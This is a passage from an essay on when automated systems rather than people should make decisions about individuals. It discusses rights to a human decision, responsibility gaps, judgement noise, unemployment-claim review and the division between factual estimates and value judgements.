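The choice in St. Louis is between need and benefit, since one family may be in the most danger while another would gain the most from a flat. If a forecast raised the second family's gain by one percentage point, that would probably not settle who should get the flat, so the families may well be on a par. Someone choosing a career commits only their own life, but a caseworker who commits to need or to benefit does so on behalf of two families. As with bail, it would be fairer for a public body to make the commitment once, for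 everyone, and a machine could then apply it. If two families were still on a par, the agency might even prefer a lottery, despite Chang's rule against coins, because it would give them the same chance.

### Being heard by someone

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one person took the trouble to look into it. The law professor Aziz Huq (2020) takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He examines several justifications for a right to a human decision and concludes that none of them works in general, although Taylor's case seems to support such a right.

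Huq replies to Taylor that a person who checks every decision may introduce more mistakes than they remove. He thinks the state owes people a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that also respects due process, privacy and equality. He also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. In a busy welfare office, a stranger may quickly judge an applicant's failings and take a dislike to her, and she might find a machine less humiliating. He considers mercy a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it.

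Huq's opponents can answer each of these points. Even a well-calibrated program can be wrong about one person, which was also the reason for letting loan applicants contest a decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) therefore argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. This addresses his worry about extra mistakes fairly well, since a person would review only disputed cases. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) deny that flaws in human judgement justify automation, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

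Huq's point about mercy also proves less than it seems to. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but a state that abolished pardons would still take away his chance to ask for one. However, officials may show more mercy to people who remind them of themselves, so an agency that allows mercy should check who receives it.

Huq makes an exception for "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", which he says machines should not make. Yet he counts bail among the decisions that machines could feasibly make. Since a bail decision includes a judgement about how much a person's liberty is worth, his exception could apply to many of the decisions he gives to machines.

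Nevada's plan for unemployment claims shows how little a right to a human decision might guarantee. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would read a claimant's hearing transcript and documents, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign the decision if they agreed, or revise it if they disagreed, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

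The claimant would have had a hearing, and a person would have signed the result. But a referee can't read a long transcript in five minutes, and one who expects an investigation after every disagreement with the AI system has a reason to agree with it. Also investigating a random sample of agreements would weaken that incentive.

*Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Tech Policy Press) finds a similar gap in Article 22 of the GDPR, which comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of a later human review. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed in all its aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He wants the law to protect people's agency in other ways instead of relying on a human in the loop.

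Access to a human decision can also be unequal. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when elites still get human judgement while most people get an automated approximation, and gives content moderation as one example. The journalist who knew Meta employees, and so got the company to act on threats against her, had something of this advantage. If influential people go to some trouble to reach a human reviewer, they presumably think the review is worth having, which is a reason to offer it to everyone.

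### Someone to answer for the outcome

In 1972 Weizenbaum warned that "no human is any longer responsible" for a machine's output, which would leave people with no basis for challenging it (quoted in Berry, *The Limits of Computation*). The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they could have predicted and controlled what it did. If a machine learns from experience, it may do something neither could have predicted, so blaming either seems unfair.

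A person put in charge of a system but given little control over it may take the blame in a way that protects the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers. The referee in Nevada could easily end up in this position.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that engineers could build military robots that respond appropriately to blame, which might help the robots avoid repeating a mistake. But relatives of a person killed by a robot may also want an explanation and an apology from someone who understands what they have lost, and a change in the robot's behaviour would not give them that.

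After Lobna Hemid was killed in Spain, the officers who had accepted VioGén's low rating could answer for the interview and for not speaking to her neighbours. Their commanders could answer for how much time the officers had, and the ministry for the questions and thresholds. VioGén doesn't learn, so someone could have predicted most of this. The gap in responsibility would be wider with one of Meta's language models, but Meta still chose to use the model and decided how thoroughly to test it. The law can also hold an institution liable for harm without finding any individual at fault. So we can keep people responsible without having a person decide every case, as long as it is clear beforehand who is responsible for what.

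### Inconsistency and delay

These arguments are all about what people can offer at their best. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, describes how people often judge in practice. It distinguishes bias, where judgements lean in the same direction, from noise, where they scatter. When underwriters at one insurance company priced the same cases, executives expected any two prices for a case to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

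Noise doesn't cancel out for the people it affects, because a defendant whose judge is too harsh isn't helped when another judge is too lenient with somebody else. For the defendant, the difference between Judges Adams and Baker in the bail example is also noise, although each had a defensible view. A machine that applied one weight to everybody would remove this difference, but people could also apply a common weight. The evidence on noise therefore supports shared standards more directly than it supports machines.

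Careful human decisions also take time, and people may fall behind on their rent while they wait. Suppose ten referees, each working six hours a day, have 3,600 unemployment claims to decide:

| Time for each ruling | Rulings a day, all ten referees | Working days to clear the claims |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 20 | 180 |
| 30 minutes | 120 | 30 |
| 5 minutes | 720 | 5 |

If each ruling took three hours, the last claimant would wait more than eight months. Cutting the time to 30 minutes would save 150 working days, and cutting it further to five minutes would save only another 25. In this example, 30-minute rulings would give the agency most of the benefit of speed while leaving referees time to read the important parts of the file.

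In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese expects many people to prefer automated government when the alternative is a perfunctory official or a wait of several years. He cites eBay's automated dispute system, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This may be partly because frequent traders have more disputes and are also more likely to return. A dispute over a purchase is also quite different from a decision that could leave someone without a home.

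### What people say they want

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested attitudes to machines in nine studies, reported in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). In the first six, people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The dislike was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel, and it persisted even when the decisions turned out well. In the last three, Bigman and Gray tried to make machines more acceptable by limiting them to giving advice, or by making them seem more able to feel or more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the dislike was hard to eliminate.

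*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports a later experiment in which people judged machines more as they would judge humans if the machines seemed better able to plan and act. Seeming able to feel did not have this effect. The experiment tested how people judge what a machine has done, not whether they want it to decide. Both studies also came before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, so attitudes may have changed.

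Public dislike of machine decisions could help to establish a right to a human one, since Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the grounds on which lawmakers have justified new human rights. But institutions can do harm by giving in to that dislike. Huq describes how the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective program for locating defective water pipes in 2018, under pressure from the community. The city went back to human decisions and found far fewer of the pipes. Whether a pipe is defective is a question of fact, and the residents would have been better off with the program. Public attitudes deserve more weight on questions that are not factual, such as which neighbourhood should get new pipes first.

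### Fact and judgement in a single case

Decisions about pipes fit Schneier's division, which gives questions of fact to machines and value judgements to people. One of Schneier's readers asked what we should do if somebody claimed that a machine was better at an ethical question too. The answer depends on why people keep the value judgements. If it is because people are better at them, machines should take on more of them as they improve. But if it is because a society is entitled to set its own priorities, the division can stay as it is, just as citizens are entitled to vote whether or not they are the best judges of policy.

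The entitlement seems the better basis, but it doesn't tell us how to sort cases, because many contain both kinds of question. Suppose a doctor requests a scan that costs $2,000 and has a 3% chance of changing the patient's treatment, and the insurer has to decide whether it is "medically necessary". The 3% is a factual estimate, and a machine might well make it best. If the insurer pays for all such scans, it will spend about $67,000 for each patient whose treatment changes. More data about scans can't show whether changing one patient's treatment is worth that much.

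Schneier's line is still useful if we draw it within the case. The machine can supply the 3%, and people can decide how much the insurer should spend for a given chance of better treatment. The line fails if the insurer asks a program to label the scan "necessary" or "unnecessary", because a judgement about money then looks like a medical finding. The 3% also depends on values. Somebody chose to count changes in treatment but not the relief of a clear result, and, as Rudner argued, somebody also decided how much evidence was enough.

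People would still have to choose how to combine everyone's values, even if there is a best answer that AI could then find more easily than they could. That answer would depend mostly on the method they chose. For example, counting every person equally can give a different result from giving extra weight to those who are worst off.

### Other dividing lines

The most intuitive alternative is to divide decisions by severity, giving small ones to machines and serious ones to people. Kozlovski rejects this because we already let machines trade stocks, assess loans and drive cars. Somebody can lose their sight if a case of diabetic eye disease is missed, which is a reason to want the most accurate reader of the eye images, whether that is a person or a machine. Severity is a better guide to how much testing a system needs than to who should decide.

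Whether somebody can undo the decision is a more helpful test, and it is one reason for approve-only rules. But a decision that is reversible on paper may be final in practice if hardly anyone appeals. Even when an appeal succeeds, restoring a shop owner's account after two months doesn't bring back the lost sales.

A third possibility is to give people the decisions where the standard itself is seriously disputed. This criterion comes closest to what makes a decision value-laden. However, that doesn't mean a person must judge each case, since a legislature could settle a standard, such as the one for bail, once for every court.

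Novel cases need a person for a different reason. Whoever wrote the rule had no view about them. But the system must recognize that a case is new before it can defer for that reason. It may misclassify a new kind of joke as a familiar kind of threat with high confidence, and then the case won't be sent to a person.

Finally, an institution could bring in a person whenever somebody objects. In 2022 a White House blueprint proposed letting people opt out of automated systems "where appropriate". Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, describes an Estonian project, then at the design stage, in which an algorithm would decide claims of up to €7,000 and a human judge would hear appeals. Relying on objections respects the wishes of the people involved and takes little staff time if few of them object. It works less well in child protection, where parents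 can object to an investigation, but when no investigation is opened the child may be too young to object.

These lines are easier to use together than to choose between, because they help with different parts of the problem. Disagreement about the standard is a reason for people to set it. A person should see individual cases that are novel or draw objections. Severity and reversibility help decide how thoroughly to check the remaining cases, and which mistake to guard against when nobody can check them all.

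### Control of the rules and control of the cases

People can control the rules, individual cases, or both. Meta's ordinary reviewers judge individual posts but must follow fixed criteria that they don't control. A legislature that set one weight for all bail decisions would control the rule without seeing any defendants.

McDowell's point that no code fits every case is a reason to let a person decide individual cases, and so is the claim to a hearing. The evidence on noise favours having people set the rules, because a common standard helps only if individual reviewers can't ignore it whenever they like. Chang's argument supports having a person decide the case when the choice concerns one person's own life, and having people set the rules when an agency chooses between families.

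Controlling the rules usually affects far more people than deciding individual cases, as the case of the Colombian police cartoon showed. But people who only write rules may never find out where those rules go wrong. Other institutions could adapt Meta's appeals circuit breaker by letting reviewers suspend a rule after making the same exception several times. The rule would stay suspended until the people who wrote it changed it or explained why it should stand.

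It also matters which people control the rules, since a few engineers picking a threshold in private would also count as human control. One of Schneier's readers remarked that value judgements would remain with those who have enough power and money to impose them. A public body can at least let applicants, patients and defendants argue about a rule before it takes effect. If a private company writes the rule, those people will often first learn of it when it goes against them.
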